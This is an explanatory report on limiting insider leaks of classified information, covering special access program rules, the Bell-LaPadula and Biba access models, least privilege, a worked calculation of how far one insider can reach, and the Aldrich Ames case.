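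Keeping the number of programs small partly conflicts with keeping few people in each. If officials fold ten small programs into one large one, each insider may be able to read ten times as much. Keeping all ten apart limits what each insider learns, but then more programs need staff, rooms and yearly reviews. A 1977 CIA study was already criticizing the agency's compartments.

### How the Defense Department organizes its programs

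In September 2024 the Defense Department rewrote its rules for special access programs in two documents, *Special Access Program Policy* (2024) and *Management, Administration, and Oversight of DoD Special Access Programs* (2024). They arrange programs in tiers, with umbrellas that group similar information at the top, compartments below them, and sub-compartments below those. The older system had three broad categories, which the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2013) listed as intelligence, acquisition, and operations and support.

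An office that wants SAP protection for something new first registers a temporary project. Within 45 days it must submit a plan describing the information in plain language, why collateral controls are insufficient and what would justify ending the protection. A working group then decides whether the information fits an existing program, needs a new one or doesn't qualify. If nobody reaches a decision within 210 days and no senior official grants a waiver, termination begins automatically.

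Under this process, the office that wants more secrecy must justify it, including to people from other offices. New umbrellas and compartments are supposed to be rare. The Secretary or Deputy Secretary must approve any new umbrella and any program that protects "new and novel" information.

The director of the department's SAP central office can approve other new compartments and sub-compartments below the umbrella if the working group agrees. This seems to conflict with Obama's order, because the department counts each program at every tier as an individual SAP, and the order gives the Secretary and the principal deputy the power to create SAPs. The department presumably sees these compartments and sub-compartments as subdivisions of programs that a senior official has already approved.

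The department has also tried to reduce its use of SAPs for space programs. Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks signed a new space classification policy that discourages SAP status, partly to let more allies take part, according to Breaking Defense's *DoD 'completely rewrites' classification policy for secret space programs* (2024). John Plumb, then the department's senior space policy official, said a program would need a technical rationale for the status, not just a military service's policy decision. His remark suggests that some programs had become SAPs without such a rationale.

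### Joining a military program

Someone already in the program must nominate each candidate and recommend them as having a need-to-know. A designated official, the access approval authority, then decides. The candidate must have a Secret or Top Secret clearance, depending on the program, accept that they may have to take a random polygraph examination, and sign an indoctrination and nondisclosure agreement. Polygraph results can't be the only basis for granting access unless the Secretary or Deputy Secretary makes an exception.

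An insider can therefore propose an accomplice but cannot approve that person's access unless the insider is also the approving official. If a colleague outside the program asks for a report, the holder may not share it and can cite the rule rather than personally refuse a friend.

Access rules are stricter in some programs than in others. Strategic Enabler SAPs protect information that calls for tighter limits on sharing, and approval stays with the program manager or a central SAP office. Joint Force Integration SAPs are meant for wider use across the military, and the department may delegate approval to the lowest practical level. For these, the approving official must also consider whether the candidate could help separate but related programs collaborate and innovate. That may be sensible for war planning, but it broadens need-to-know to include what a person might usefully contribute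 as well as what the job requires.

The tiers can widen access too. Someone approved for a program also gets access to the programs beneath it, unless the director of the central office makes an exception. An insider approved for an umbrella can therefore expose much more than one approved for a single sub-compartment. Each year the Deputy Secretary also approves an access structure that gives people in certain posts access to all of the department's SAPs. Those people are probably few, but any one of them could expose far more than an ordinary member of a program.

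Work takes place in an accredited SAP facility. A facility accredited for Top Secret may handle material from any of the department's programs up to that level, though offices may need an agreement to share the facility. The walls separate SAP material from the rest of the building but not necessarily one program from another. Staff depend on separate files, accounts and conversations to keep programs apart.

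The Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Security Manual* (2025) also regulates inventories, copying, inspections at entrances and exits, electronic devices, and the debriefings that end a person's access. The department keeps one central record of who has access and which facilities are accredited. Its central office must tell the directors of the other SAP offices when someone's access is suspended or revoked. If that person belongs to several programs, one office's suspicions can then prompt the others to act.

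A program that has ended may still need protection. The department can archive it, which keeps the security rules in place but limits access to the SAP offices responsible for it and anyone they later approve. Former members lose access even if they remain in the same jobs.

### Acknowledged, unacknowledged and waived programs

The Department of Defense recognizes two types of SAP. Officials may confirm that an acknowledged program exists but keep the details classified. They may not reveal the existence of an unacknowledged program to anyone without authorization. The Secretary can also designate some unacknowledged programs as waived, which tightens access controls and reduces what Congress receives through normal reporting.

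Section 119 of Title 10, the part of the U.S. Code that covers the armed forces, sets the rules for reporting special access programs to Congress. Congress passed the section in 1987 and later amended it to bar the Defense Department from starting a program until 30 days after notifying the defense committees. These are the armed services and appropriations committees of each chamber, plus the appropriations committees' defense subcommittees.

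The section also required two reports a year. One gave a short description, milestones and costs for each program, and the other justified each new program and identified existing ones that resembled it. According to a note in the U.S. Code, these requirements ended on December 31, 2021. The duties to report planned declassification or changes in a program's classification, normally 14 days ahead, do not depend on the annual reports.

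| Type | What the public may learn | What Congress learns |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged | That it exists | Notice before it starts; members of the relevant committees may have access |
| Unacknowledged | Nothing | The same as for an acknowledged program |
| Waived | Nothing | Details left out of reports go to the chair and ranking minority member of each defense committee |

The distinction between acknowledged and unacknowledged programs mainly affects the public and cleared people outside the program. For Congress, the waiver matters more. Section 119 names six committees and subcommittees, so the Secretary has to give the withheld details, and the reasons for withholding them, to at most twelve legislators. The department's instruction also gives access to the committees' staff directors, one security manager for each committee, and the leaders of the intelligence committees for programs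 within their jurisdiction. The Secretary or Deputy Secretary must approve anyone else.

The waiver power applies to information in reports and, by its wording, does not let the Secretary skip the notice to the defense committees or the 30-day wait. An oversight committee of senior defense officials reviews every waived program each year to decide whether it should stay waived.

Waived programs expose very little to an ordinary insider because so few people know of them. But that also means few outsiders could notice if a program was failing or breaking the law.

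Other parts of the government have similar duties. The U.S. Code's *Reports relating to certain special access programs and similar programs* requires covered departments and agencies to report to their oversight committees by February 1 each year. Under another provision of the Code, some bodies outside those rules must notify congressional leaders of a new program, wait 30 days and brief them before spending money on it.

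The military can also restrict a project without making it a SAP. Under "alternative compensatory control measures", an office gives the project a nickname and keeps a list of people allowed to know about it. Section 119a of Title 10 provides for reports to Congress on these projects too, which makes it harder to avoid scrutiny by choosing these measures over a SAP.

### What a compartment adds to need-to-know

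Under ordinary need-to-know, the holder of a document decides who else may have it, usually when someone asks. In a compartment, an approving official has already listed who may have access, so the holder only has to check whether the person asking is on the list. This removes much of the social pressure on the holder, and it works even when the two people have never met.

The list also helps investigators after a leak. If the document came from a program with 40 members, they can start with those people, whereas for an ordinary Top Secret report on a shared network they may have to start with everyone who could have opened it. An insider who understands this may be less willing to risk a leak, but the list gives no protection against a member whose disloyalty is still unknown.

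Keeping compartmented material in a separate room or computer system stops people who have a clearance but no access to the compartment from finding it by searching. A compartment doesn't provide this protection if its files sit on a network that thousands of people can search without a check for compartment access.

These arrangements also do little when approvals are too broad. The approved room and separate network at Otis kept out people without TS-SCI access, but Teixeira had that access. Smaller compartments would have reduced what he could take.

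Need-to-know still applies within a compartment, but it again depends largely on members' judgment and how the files are organized. A propulsion engineer in an aircraft program may have no reason to read about its radar. If both subjects are in the same compartment and folder, the engineer can copy both. Sub-compartments can separate the subjects, but someone has to predict that the two groups won't need each other's files, and such predictions become less reliable as the divisions get smaller.

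## The access rules as a formal model

Levels, compartments and need-to-know developed when documents were on paper and a person checked each request. In the 1960s several users began to share one computer, and the armed forces wanted people with different clearances to do the same. Software then had to check the requests, so programmers needed a version of the rules exact enough to turn into code.

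ADEPT-50, one of the first shared computer systems to model the access rules formally, used set theory. Weissman's 1969 paper *Security Controls in the ADEPT-50 Time-Sharing System* described how it gave every user, terminal, job and file a profile of three properties, corresponding to classification, compartments and need-to-know. A few years later a panel led by James Anderson concluded that a secure computer had to rest on a rigorous model, according to a 1976 history in IEEE TCSP's collection *Early Computer Security Papers, Part I*.

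David Bell and Leonard LaPadula developed the best-known model at the MITRE Corporation, a research organization working for the Air Force. In *Secure Computer Systems* (1973), they set out to capture security "in the usual military and governmental senses". McLean (1987) still described their model as the most widely accepted basis for verifying that a system is secure.

### Labels and dominance

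In the model, a label is a pair of a level and a set of compartments. A Secret report on satellite images might have the label (Secret, {TK}), and a Top Secret paper that also draws on intercepted communications might have (Top Secret, {SI, TK}). Each person also has a label, which combines their clearance with the compartments they have joined.

One label dominates another if its level is at least as high and its set contains every compartment in the other's set:

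(L₁, C₁) dominates (L₂, C₂) if and only if L₁ ≥ L₂ and C₁ ⊇ C₂

The levels, from lowest to highest, are Unclassified, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. Every label dominates itself, and (Top Secret, {SI, TK}) dominates (Secret, {TK}).

Sometimes neither of two labels dominates the other. *Multilevel Security*, a tutorial from Michigan Technological University, gives the label (Secret, {SSNXX-propulsor, acoustics}) to a submarine engineer and (Top Secret, {CIA-agents}) to the locations of CIA operatives. The engineer can't read those locations, and someone with the second label can't read the propulsor design, even though Top Secret is the higher level.

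Each compartment is either in a set or absent from it, so 20 compartments allow 2^20, or 1,048,576, different sets. With four levels, there are 4 × 2^20, or 4,194,304, possible labels, and one more compartment would double that number. A person with the label (Top Secret, {SI, TK}) dominates 16 of these labels, because each of the four levels can be combined with four sets of compartments (none, SI, TK, or both). The person may still be able to read a large share of the documents, because an agency may keep most of its files under a handful of labels, and those could be among the 16.

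### The read rule

Bell and LaPadula divided a computer system into subjects, which are running programs that act for users, and objects, which are files and anything else that holds information. At any moment the system has a record of which subjects have which objects open, a label for each subject and object, and a table of permissions. The system is in a secure state if the label of each subject dominates the label of every object it has open. They called any other state a compromise.

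They then proved that a system stays secure if it starts in a secure state, never changes a label, and opens an object only if the access passes this check. The proof is by induction. Each step leaves existing accesses unchanged and adds only ones that pass the check, so a secure state always leads to another secure state. Engineers can therefore verify the code that opens files instead of every sequence of requests that users might make.

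A second version of the theorem allows labels to change, as long as subjects' labels only rise and objects' labels only fall, because such changes can't make an existing access improper. However, a computer that gave every user a Top Secret clearance and every compartment would also satisfy this version. The theorem guarantees that the system enforces its labels, but the labels can be wrong. McLean made a related point when he wrote that security is hard to prove because the concept is hard to define.

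### The write rule

The read rule alone fails against a Trojan horse, a program that secretly works against the person using it. Suppose an analyst with a Top Secret clearance runs a program that counts the words in a Top Secret report. A colleague with a Secret clearance wrote the program and hid in it an instruction to copy the report into a Secret file. The program runs with the analyst's access, so it can read the report and make the copy, and the colleague can then read the Top Secret text in the Secret file. The read rule allows every step, because the analyst's label dominates the report's label and the colleague's label dominates the copy's.

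Bell (1974), in *Secure Computer Systems*, the third volume of the MITRE series, explained why the system must stop a program from reading one file and writing to another with a lower label. The program might copy information from the first file into the second, which would then be more sensitive than its label shows, and the system could no longer control who reads that information. This applies even to a program that would never misuse the access, because the system has to refuse in advance. Bell also had bugs and unexpected side effects in mind, so the rule guards against accidents as well as hostile code.

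He called it the *-property, or star property. Each program has a current label, which can be any label that its user's own label dominates. There are separate conditions for three kinds of access:

- To read a file, the program's current label must dominate the file's label.
- To append to a file, which means adding to it without seeing its contents, the file's label must dominate the program's current label.
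- To write to a file, which in this model means both seeing and changing it, the two labels must be equal.

People often shorten the rules to "no read up, no write down". An analyst can still write an unclassified memo by temporarily working at Unclassified, where her programs can't read anything higher.

Bell's rules check only the files that a program has open when it changes its current label. A program might therefore read a Top Secret file, close it, move down to Secret and write out what it kept in memory. Engineers can prevent this by also labeling the program's working memory, or by starting a fresh program at the new label.

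### The separate need-to-know table

A program must also have permission in a table with a row for each subject and a column for each object. Each entry lists the kinds of access the subject may have to the object. In Bell's version, an ordinary program can read a file only if the entry includes reading and the program passes the label checks.

Bell and LaPadula called compartments "needs-to-know categories", but the table is closer to need-to-know as Clinton's order defines it, because the people who control a file decide who may use it. In Bell's version, anyone who can write to a file's directory can change the file's permissions.

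In their 1975 tutorial *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder call a control on a file discretionary if the file's creator can change the control. The effects of such a control are hard to predict. In the tutorial's first part, *Basic Principles of Information Protection*, they explain that to find out whether a user named O'Hara could ever get at a particular file, someone would have to check whether he has permission, whether he can change the permissions, whether he can change who may change them, and so on.

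Labels are more robust because ordinary users can't change them. A Trojan horse might add the colleague's name to the permissions for the analyst's report, but the read rule would still block him from reading it.

The first theorem holds whatever the table contains. Bell and LaPadula pointed out that designers could therefore choose rules that never let users gain access to information, and the system would still count as secure.

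### A worked example

A hypothetical analyst studying a foreign port has the label (Top Secret, {SI, TK}), and her programs are running at that label. She tries to use four documents.

| Document | Label | Her entry in the table | Can she read it? | Can she add to it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite report on the port | Secret, {TK} | Read, write | Yes | No |
| Assessment of a navy in another region | Top Secret, {SI, TK} | None | No | No |
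| Informant's report on the port | Secret, {HCS} | Read | No | No |
| Combined file on the port | Top Secret, {SI, TK, HCS} | Append | No | Yes |

She can read the satellite report because her level is higher and her set includes TK. The table would also let her edit it, but the write rule forbids this because her programs might add information from Top Secret or SI material. If she finds a mistake, she can correct it in a session at (Secret, {TK}). She can't open any intercepts during that session.

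The navy assessment has exactly her label, so only the table keeps her out.

She can't read the informant's report, although its level is lower than hers, because her set of compartments lacks HCS, the control system for human sources. She can't read the combined file for the same reason. She can add a paragraph to that file because its label dominates hers, so what she adds will be at least as protected as before.

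### Trusted programs and label creep

If every program had to follow the write rule, information could never move to a lower label. Nobody could declassify a document on the system, or cut the paragraphs about human sources from a CIA report so that an engineer without HCS access could read the rest. Bell therefore exempted trusted programs from the rule, but only if somebody had demonstrated that they would not mix information in the way the rule was meant to prevent.

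That demonstration may be feasible for a small program that prints pages with the right markings. It is much harder for a program that lets an official lower a document's label, because the program can work correctly while the official releases something harmful. The write rule gives no protection if the official is disloyal.

Agencies need these exceptions partly because labels tend to rise. ADEPT-50 tracked the classification of all the data that went into a file and gave the output the highest level it found. This is safe, but it ignores what the output contains. If a program reads a Top Secret report and then writes a list of public holidays, the list is labelled Top Secret.

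Compartments accumulate in the same way. A paper that uses one SI report and one TK report needs a label with both compartments, so fewer people can read it than could read either source. This label creep produces overclassification even when no official makes a mistake. Staff can review the files and lower their labels, which takes time and trusted programs, or the agency can give people higher labels than their work requires, which is easier but lets each insider read more.

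### Covert channels

A covert channel passes information through a feature of the computer that its designers did not intend for communication. Under the write rule, a Trojan horse running at Top Secret cannot write to any lower file, but it can keep the processor busy for one second to signal a 1, or leave it idle for one second to signal a 0. A Secret program on the same computer can time its own work and record the pattern. This does not break the write rule, because the Trojan horse has not written to a lower file.

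At one bit per second, a 256-bit encryption key would take just over four minutes to leak. A page of 3,000 characters, at eight bits each, would take 6 hours and 40 minutes. Slow channels can therefore be a serious threat to keys and passwords even if they are nearly useless for stealing an archive.

*Lattice-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, 1993) places covert channels beyond the scope of access controls like these. Saltzer and Schroeder advised designers to keep shared mechanisms to a minimum, because each one could become a path for information between users. Designers can also give every label a fixed share of processor time, but this wastes some of that time.

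Directories can leak as well. Bell described a file whose name is itself secret. If the file is listed in an unclassified directory, anyone who can read the directory learns the name. He concluded that directories need labels too.

Covert channels mainly help hostile software. A disloyal analyst who can read a page on her screen does not need one, because she can memorize the page or copy it by hand.

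### Secrecy without correctness

Saltzer and Schroeder distinguished three kinds of security violation: the unauthorized release of information, its unauthorized modification, and the unauthorized denial of its use. The Bell-LaPadula rules deal with the first. Preventing the release of information does not ensure that it is true or available when someone needs it.

The write rule even permits some kinds of sabotage. With 20 compartments, the analyst's programs could append text at 262,144 labels, which are Top Secret with SI, TK and any combination of the other 18 compartments. Only the table could stop her from adding a false paragraph to a file she isn't allowed to read.

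Kenneth Biba, who also worked at MITRE, proposed a model for this problem in the mid-1970s. His labels grade information by reliability instead of secrecy. Under his strict policy, a program may read only data that is at least as reliable as its own label, and may change only data that is no more reliable. A navigation program with a high label can't take a ship's position from an unchecked source, and a program with a low label can't alter high-label charts.

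Biba's rules are the reverse of Bell and LaPadula's. If an agency used one set of labels for both secrecy and reliability, programs could read and write only files with exactly their own label. The agency needs separate labels because the two often differ. For example, a storm warning is public but has to be accurate.

### What an authorized reader can still do

Bell and LaPadula's proof covers only what happens inside the computer, which they described as "only part of a total system". The proof leaves out most of what a disloyal person would do. Once the analyst has permission to read a file, the model doesn't limit what she does with its contents outside the computer, such as photographing the screen or telling a friend what she read.

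The model also doesn't limit how many files a user opens or how quickly. If Teixeira's labels covered the reports he read, he could still have read them on a network that followed the read and write rules perfectly, and only a stricter permission table could have stopped him.

In 1980 Anderson studied audit trails, the logs of what users do on a computer. According to the summary in the IEEE TCSP collection, he wrote that as computers acquired access controls, logs would be almost the only way to detect "authorized but excessive" actions.

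### Least privilege

An agency can also authorize less access from the start. Saltzer and Schroeder's tutorial includes least privilege among its eight design principles, meaning that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Saltzer's narrower 1974 version, quoted in lecture slides by Seamons (2017), covered every program but only "privileged" users. Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* (2012) explains that Saltzer drew the earlier principles from his work on Multics, a shared computer system with unusually thorough security.

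Saltzer and Schroeder argued for least privilege, the principle that programs and users should have only the access they need, mainly because it limits the damage from accidents and errors. If a program can change only one file, a bug in it can damage only that file. The principle also leaves fewer privileged programs that can interfere with each other, and fewer for investigators to check if somebody misuses a privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder gave the military's need-to-know rule as an example. The rule limits disloyal and careless users alike, because both can do only what their accounts allow.

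A clearance depends on a judgment about the person, whereas least privilege grants permissions according to the task. Under least privilege, a general and a newly hired clerk with the same task should get the same permissions for it, regardless of the general's long record of loyalty. Those permissions should end with the task, whereas a clearance may last for years.

This also makes least privilege suitable for programs, whose backgrounds nobody can investigate. Under the Bell-LaPadula rules, the word-counting program can read any file that the analyst's current label dominates and her table entries allow. Under least privilege, it can only read the one report and display a number, so if it contains a Trojan horse, it has no file to copy the report into.

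Someone has to work out what each task requires, which is easy for counting words but hard for open-ended research. The difficulty is similar for AI agents, which carry out tasks through software tools. Researchers now apply information-flow controls to these agents too. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) points out that the right permissions for an agent are known only once its user has specified the task.

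Some of Saltzer and Schroeder's other principles help enforce least privilege. With fail-safe defaults, nobody has access unless someone grants it, so a mistake usually produces a refusal that the user will notice and report. Complete mediation means the system checks every access against current permissions, even if it allowed the same access a moment ago. Without this, someone who has changed jobs might go on reading files because the system had allowed it before.

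Separation of privilege requires two keys, which different people can hold, so that a single breach of trust is not enough to defeat the protection. Saltzer and Schroeder's example is a nuclear weapon that fires only if two people both give the correct command. This works better for actions such as a launch than for reading, because an analyst who has read a file still knows what it says.

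## How much one insider can give away: a worked calculation

Need-to-know, compartments and least privilege all limit a person's reach, the share of protected information they can get at in practice. A simple model shows how much these limits help when vetting fails. Its numbers are hypothetical, chosen to keep the arithmetic easy.

An agency has 1,000 cleared staff, ten of whom are computer administrators. Each person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being disloyal, independently of the others. A disloyal person gives away everything they can access, and loyal people give away nothing.

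### Everyone can read everything

A document stays secret only if all 1,000 people are loyal. The chance of that is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, so the chance that it leaks is:

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

Either all the documents leak or none do, because everyone can reach every document and one traitor can take them all. There is a 26% chance of two or more traitors, but the extra ones do no further harm.

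### Twenty compartments

Now the agency divides its holdings into 20 equal compartments and admits each ordinary employee to two of them, at random. That puts 99 ordinary staff in each compartment. The administrators still see everything, so 109 people can open any given document, and the chance that it leaks is:

1 − 0.999^109 ≈ 10%

The average reach is 10.9% of the holdings, because 990 people can access a tenth of them and ten people can access all of them. The expected loss, meaning the average share of the holdings that would leak across many identical agencies, falls from 63% to 10%.

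Compartments leave the chance that at least one of the 1,000 is disloyal at 63%, but they cut what a typical traitor takes to a tenth of the holdings.

The list of suspects also shrinks, from 1,000 people to 109, which can affect whether a leak is investigated. *Classification Duration Based on the Probability of Unauthorized Disclosure*, an appendix on secrecy policy from the early 1990s, cites a 1988 panel discussion of how the Justice Department responds to requests for leak inquiries. The department often asks first how many people had access, and if the answer is several hundred, it probably won't investigate.

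If one person leaks from two compartments, investigators can compare the membership lists. About five ordinary employees belong to both compartments in any pair, so with the ten administrators there are about 15 suspects. If the leaks come from three compartments, no ordinary employee could have done it alone. This method works only if the lists are accurate and the agency knows which documents got out.

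### Administrators

Ten administrators are 1% of the staff, but they are ten of the 109 people who can leak any given document, so they account for about 9% of the expected loss. Any one of them could leak every document, so the worst case is still a 100% loss. The chance that at least one of them is disloyal is about 1%.

Real organizations may have many more administrators. Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026) found that many companies give administrative rights to about 5% of users, and some to nearly 30%. Oso sells access-control software, so it has an interest in alarming results. The table applies those shares to the hypothetical agency, with everyone else still in two compartments.

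| Administrators | People who can open a document | Chance that it leaks | Administrators' share of expected loss | Chance that an administrator is disloyal |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 109 | 10% | 9% | 1% |
| 50 | 145 | 14% | 34% | 5% |
| 300 | 370 | 31% | 81% | 26% |

With 300 administrators, the compartments hardly matter, because almost all the risk comes from people who can ignore them.

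The agency could instead keep its ten administrators and limit each to the files of two compartments. The chance that a document leaks would fall only from 10.3% to 9.5%, but the largest share of documents that any one insider could take would fall from 100% to 10%. An agency that looked only at averages would probably not restrict its administrators' access.

Administrators matter more in small compartments. If the agency admits only 20 ordinary staff to its most sensitive compartment, the ten administrators are a third of the people who can betray it. If it admits only five, the administrators are two-thirds.

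### Access that nobody removes

People change jobs, and their new posts require access to new compartments. An employee who starts with two, gains two more every three years and never loses the old ones has ten after 12 years, which is half the holdings.

If the ordinary staff are spread evenly among newcomers and people with three, six, nine and 12 years' service, they have six compartments each on average. About 307 people can then open a given document, and the chance that it leaks is 26%, two and a half times what it would be if the agency removed old access promptly. This happens even though nobody has broken a rule and every permission was justified when it was granted.

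The evidence on how often organizations leave old access in place comes mostly from companies that sell remedies for it:

- Oso analyzed 3.6 billion permissions held by 2.4 million workers and found that the workers had not used 96% of them over 90 days. They had opened 9% of the sensitive records they could reach.
- BetaNews' *Identity and permissions present a major security challenge* covers a vendor's finding that deactivated accounts held 16.5% of all the permissions assigned to users.
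- TechRadar's *Insider risk on the rise* covers a survey of 1,000 technology and security chiefs, 48% of whom admitted that former staff still had access.

Oso's figure of 96% overstates the excess access. In most applications, only about four workers in 100 did anything, so many of the unused permissions belong to people who never used the software. Those who did use it left 83% of their permissions unused. An unused permission may still be necessary, since an accountant might open the audit files only once a year. But so many permissions went unused that much of this access is probably surplus.

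Programs also get more permissions than they need. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) compared what developers had granted to 789 cloud applications with what the code needed. The median application had nine permissions and needed one, while the mean was 683 granted and 2.4 needed. Part of the excess comes from wildcards, single entries that each grant a whole family of permissions. Most developers had also written one policy for an entire application. The few who wrote a separate policy for each function granted far fewer unneeded permissions, which is the same effect as dividing files into compartments.

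None of these figures comes from a classified network, where stricter rules may keep the excess smaller.

People also remember classified information after they lose access to it. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) covers 209 Americans who had committed espionage-related offenses. Of the 62 who had no clearance when they began, ten relied on their memory of classified information.

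### Time before detection

So far the holdings have been fixed, but agencies keep producing documents. If this one writes 10,000 a year, spread evenly across the compartments, the loss of new material is:

reach × 10,000 × years undetected

An ordinary insider with access to two compartments exposes 500 new documents in six months and 5,000 in five years. An administrator exposes 50,000 in five years. Halving the time to detection protects as many new documents as halving the insider's access.

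An insider can do more damage over a long career if they keep old access as they gain new access. Over 12 years, an insider who always has access to two compartments exposes 12,000 new documents. One who starts with two, gains two more every three years and keeps them all exposes 30,000.

Quick detection does less to protect documents that already exist, because an insider on a computer network may be able to copy years of files in a few days. Only limiting how many files each insider can open protects those documents.

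Long spying careers have become less common among the people Herbig studied. Of those who began between 1947 and 1979, 37% spied for five years or more, compared with 26% of those who began in the 1980s and 18% of those who began later. Some of this decline may not be real. The study ends in 2015, so someone who began in 2012 could not have reached five years, and it leaves out spies who have not been caught.

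### Whether 1 in 1,000 is realistic

*Classification Duration Based on the Probability of Unauthorized Disclosure* uses a similar model and puts the chance that a cleared person is a spy at about 1 in 100,000, based on publicly reported cases, with a possible error of a factor of ten. If every leak to the press in Washington counted as a betrayal, the rate might be between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000.

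In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) estimated the yearly chance that any one person who knew a secret would expose it. He used three secrets that had come out: the National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance program, the Tuskegee syphilis study, in which American health officials left infected men untreated, and faulty forensic work at the FBI. For each, he took the number of people who might have known and the years until exposure, and assumed that the chance of exposure was at least 50% by then. His estimates ranged from about 4 in a million for PRISM and Tuskegee to 245 in a million for the FBI.

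A person reaches a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking the secret after about four years at the FBI rate and after more than two centuries at the PRISM rate. Grimes meant his figures as lower limits and deliberately overcounted the people involved, counting the agency's entire staff for PRISM. But he used only secrets that came out, and his rates include accidents and whistleblowing as well as disloyalty.

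The model's rate of 1 in 1,000 is therefore probably too high for spying, though not absurd for leaks of every kind over a career. Changing the rate affects the size of the losses much more than the benefit of compartments. At 1 in 100,000, the chance that a document leaks is 1% if everyone can read it and 0.11% with compartments, a ninefold reduction compared with sixfold at 1 in 1,000.

### Unequal compartments

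Real compartments differ in value. If one of the 20 holds half the total value and the other 19 share the rest equally, the expected loss from an ordinary insider is still 10% of the total value. But one in ten ordinary employees belongs to the valuable compartment and can take about 53%, while the others can take about 5%.

The agency can respond by admitting fewer people to the valuable compartment. Cutting its ordinary members from 99 to 20, while keeping the ten administrators, lowers the chance that it leaks from 10% to 3%. But if it is also the most useful compartment, managers will want more people in it, and the information that most needs protection will then be the least protected.

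### Fragments and conversation

Compartments also protect less if people can work out a secret from other sources. If reports in either of two other compartments would let a reader infer it, about 291 people across the three compartments could learn the secret, and the chance of a leak is 25%. The access list for the original compartment still has only 109 names, so investigators would start with an incomplete list.

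Colleagues who talk have much the same effect. If every ordinary employee learns the contents of one extra compartment from friends, the chance of a leak rises from 10% to 15%.

Loyal people can also leak secrets through careless talk. *Classification Duration Based on the Probability of Unauthorized Disclosure* assumes that this risk grows with the number of pairs of people who know the secret and might discuss it where others can hear. For N people, that number is N(N − 1)/2. A group of 1,000 contains 499,500 pairs, while ten isolated groups of 100 contain 49,500 in total. General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime atomic bomb project, wanted compartments for a different reason, so that a spy would know as little as possible.

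In the hypothetical agency, compartments reduce the number of pairs of people who both know a given document from 499,500 to 5,886, or about 85-fold. That would make compartments far better at preventing careless talk than at limiting betrayal if everyone in the agency talked to everyone else. But according to the appendix, nobody in a large organization does, and a group of 1,000 may behave like one of 300 or fewer. With 300, there would be 44,850 pairs and the reduction would be only about eightfold, close to the figure for betrayal.

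### Spies who stay within their access, and spies who pool it

The model assumes that insiders take only what their own access allows. Camp and Williams's *Preliminary Results from a Comparative Analysis of Counterintelligence and Insider Threat Mitigation*, a Sandia National Laboratories study of ten spies, gives some support for this. Eight took information they came across in their normal duties. Two who asked about subjects outside their work aroused suspicion. Camp and Williams picked the cases to illustrate a range of lessons, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere.

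Conspirators can get around compartments without requesting unusual access. Five ordinary employees in different compartments can read half the holdings between them, and ten can read everything. If people became disloyal independently of one another, such a ring would be very unlikely. But among the recruited Americans in Herbig's study who began spying after 1990, 41% were recruited by a friend or relative. Of the 62 offenders without a clearance, 21 used an accomplice who had current access.

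A spy with access to two compartments can read twice as much with help from a friend who has access to two others, but no more if the friend has access to the same two. Agencies usually check each person's access separately, so they could easily miss a married couple who can read four compartments between them.

### Setting an acceptable loss

An agency could also use the model to decide how widely to share. In 2004 JASON, a panel of scientists that advises the Defense Department, proposed deciding how many secret documents the country could tolerate losing each year and then sharing information up to that limit, according to Secrecy News' *JASON Panel Calls for "Radical Change" of Classification System* (2004). The panel thought minimizing risk was the wrong aim.

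If the hypothetical agency accepted up to a 20% chance that any given document leaks, it could give each ordinary employee four compartments instead of two. The chance would then be 19%.

The answer depends on the rate of disloyalty, which nobody knows to within a factor of ten. If 1 in 10,000 people were disloyal, the agency could let all 1,000 people read everything and the chance of a leak would be less than 10%, well inside the limit. But one traitor could still take everything, so the agency would also need to limit how much any one person can access.

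## What inquiries into four major losses found

Inquiries into real betrayals have examined the two quantities that mattered in the hypothetical agency: how much an insider can reach and how long the insider goes unnoticed. In *A Review of FBI Security Programs* (2002), the Commission for Review of FBI Security Programs looked for changes that would minimize the harm a disloyal employee could do and shorten the time before detection. It is usually called the Webster Commission after its chairman, William Webster, who had led both the FBI and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA).

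A commission studied Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow. Other inquiries covered Aldrich Ames of the CIA, Edward Snowden at the National Security Agency (NSA), and the theft of the CIA's hacking tools. Vetting had cleared all four insiders, so the damage depended largely on what they could access and how soon somebody noticed.

### Aldrich Ames

Ames joined the CIA full time in 1962 and spent most of his career in the Directorate of Operations, which recruits and runs foreign sources. In September 1983 he became head of a branch that checked whether the agency's Soviet sources were genuine and whether anyone had exposed them. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994), in that post he could learn about every CIA operation worldwide that involved Soviet intelligence officers.

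On April 16, 1985, Aldrich Ames left a letter at the Soviet embassy in Washington asking for $50,000. On June 13 he gave a Soviet diplomat between five and seven pounds of messages that identified more than ten senior CIA and FBI sources. He had carried them out of CIA headquarters in plastic bags, knowing that the agency no longer examined the packages its employees took out.

The CIA lost more than 20 operations in this period. Edward Lee Howard, a dismissed officer who was also helping the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, could plausibly have betrayed fewer than half of them. Over nine years, Ames exposed more than 100 covert operations and more than 30 people spying for Western services, according to the Webster Commission. The Soviet authorities executed several of these people.

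Need-to-know would have done little to prevent the June handover, because someone who compares cases for signs of betrayal has to see many cases. But the CIA could have given the job to someone else. After Ames announced that he would marry a Colombian citizen, the counterintelligence staff recommended moving him to a less sensitive post. The head of the directorate accepted the recommendation, but the Senate committee found no record that managers did anything more. After a transfer, Ames would still have known the names he had already learned, but he would have lost access to new cases and to the files he carried out.

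Later in his career, Ames also had access that his work did not require. The Webster Commission quotes the CIA's inspector general, Frederick Hitz, who found that officials took no specific precautions to limit Ames's computer access, and once expanded it even though managers had expressed concern about his trustworthiness. When Ames logged on, he was surprised to find information about double agents, people who pretend to spy for one side while working for the other. He had no established need to know about these cases, and he betrayed a significant amount of the data.

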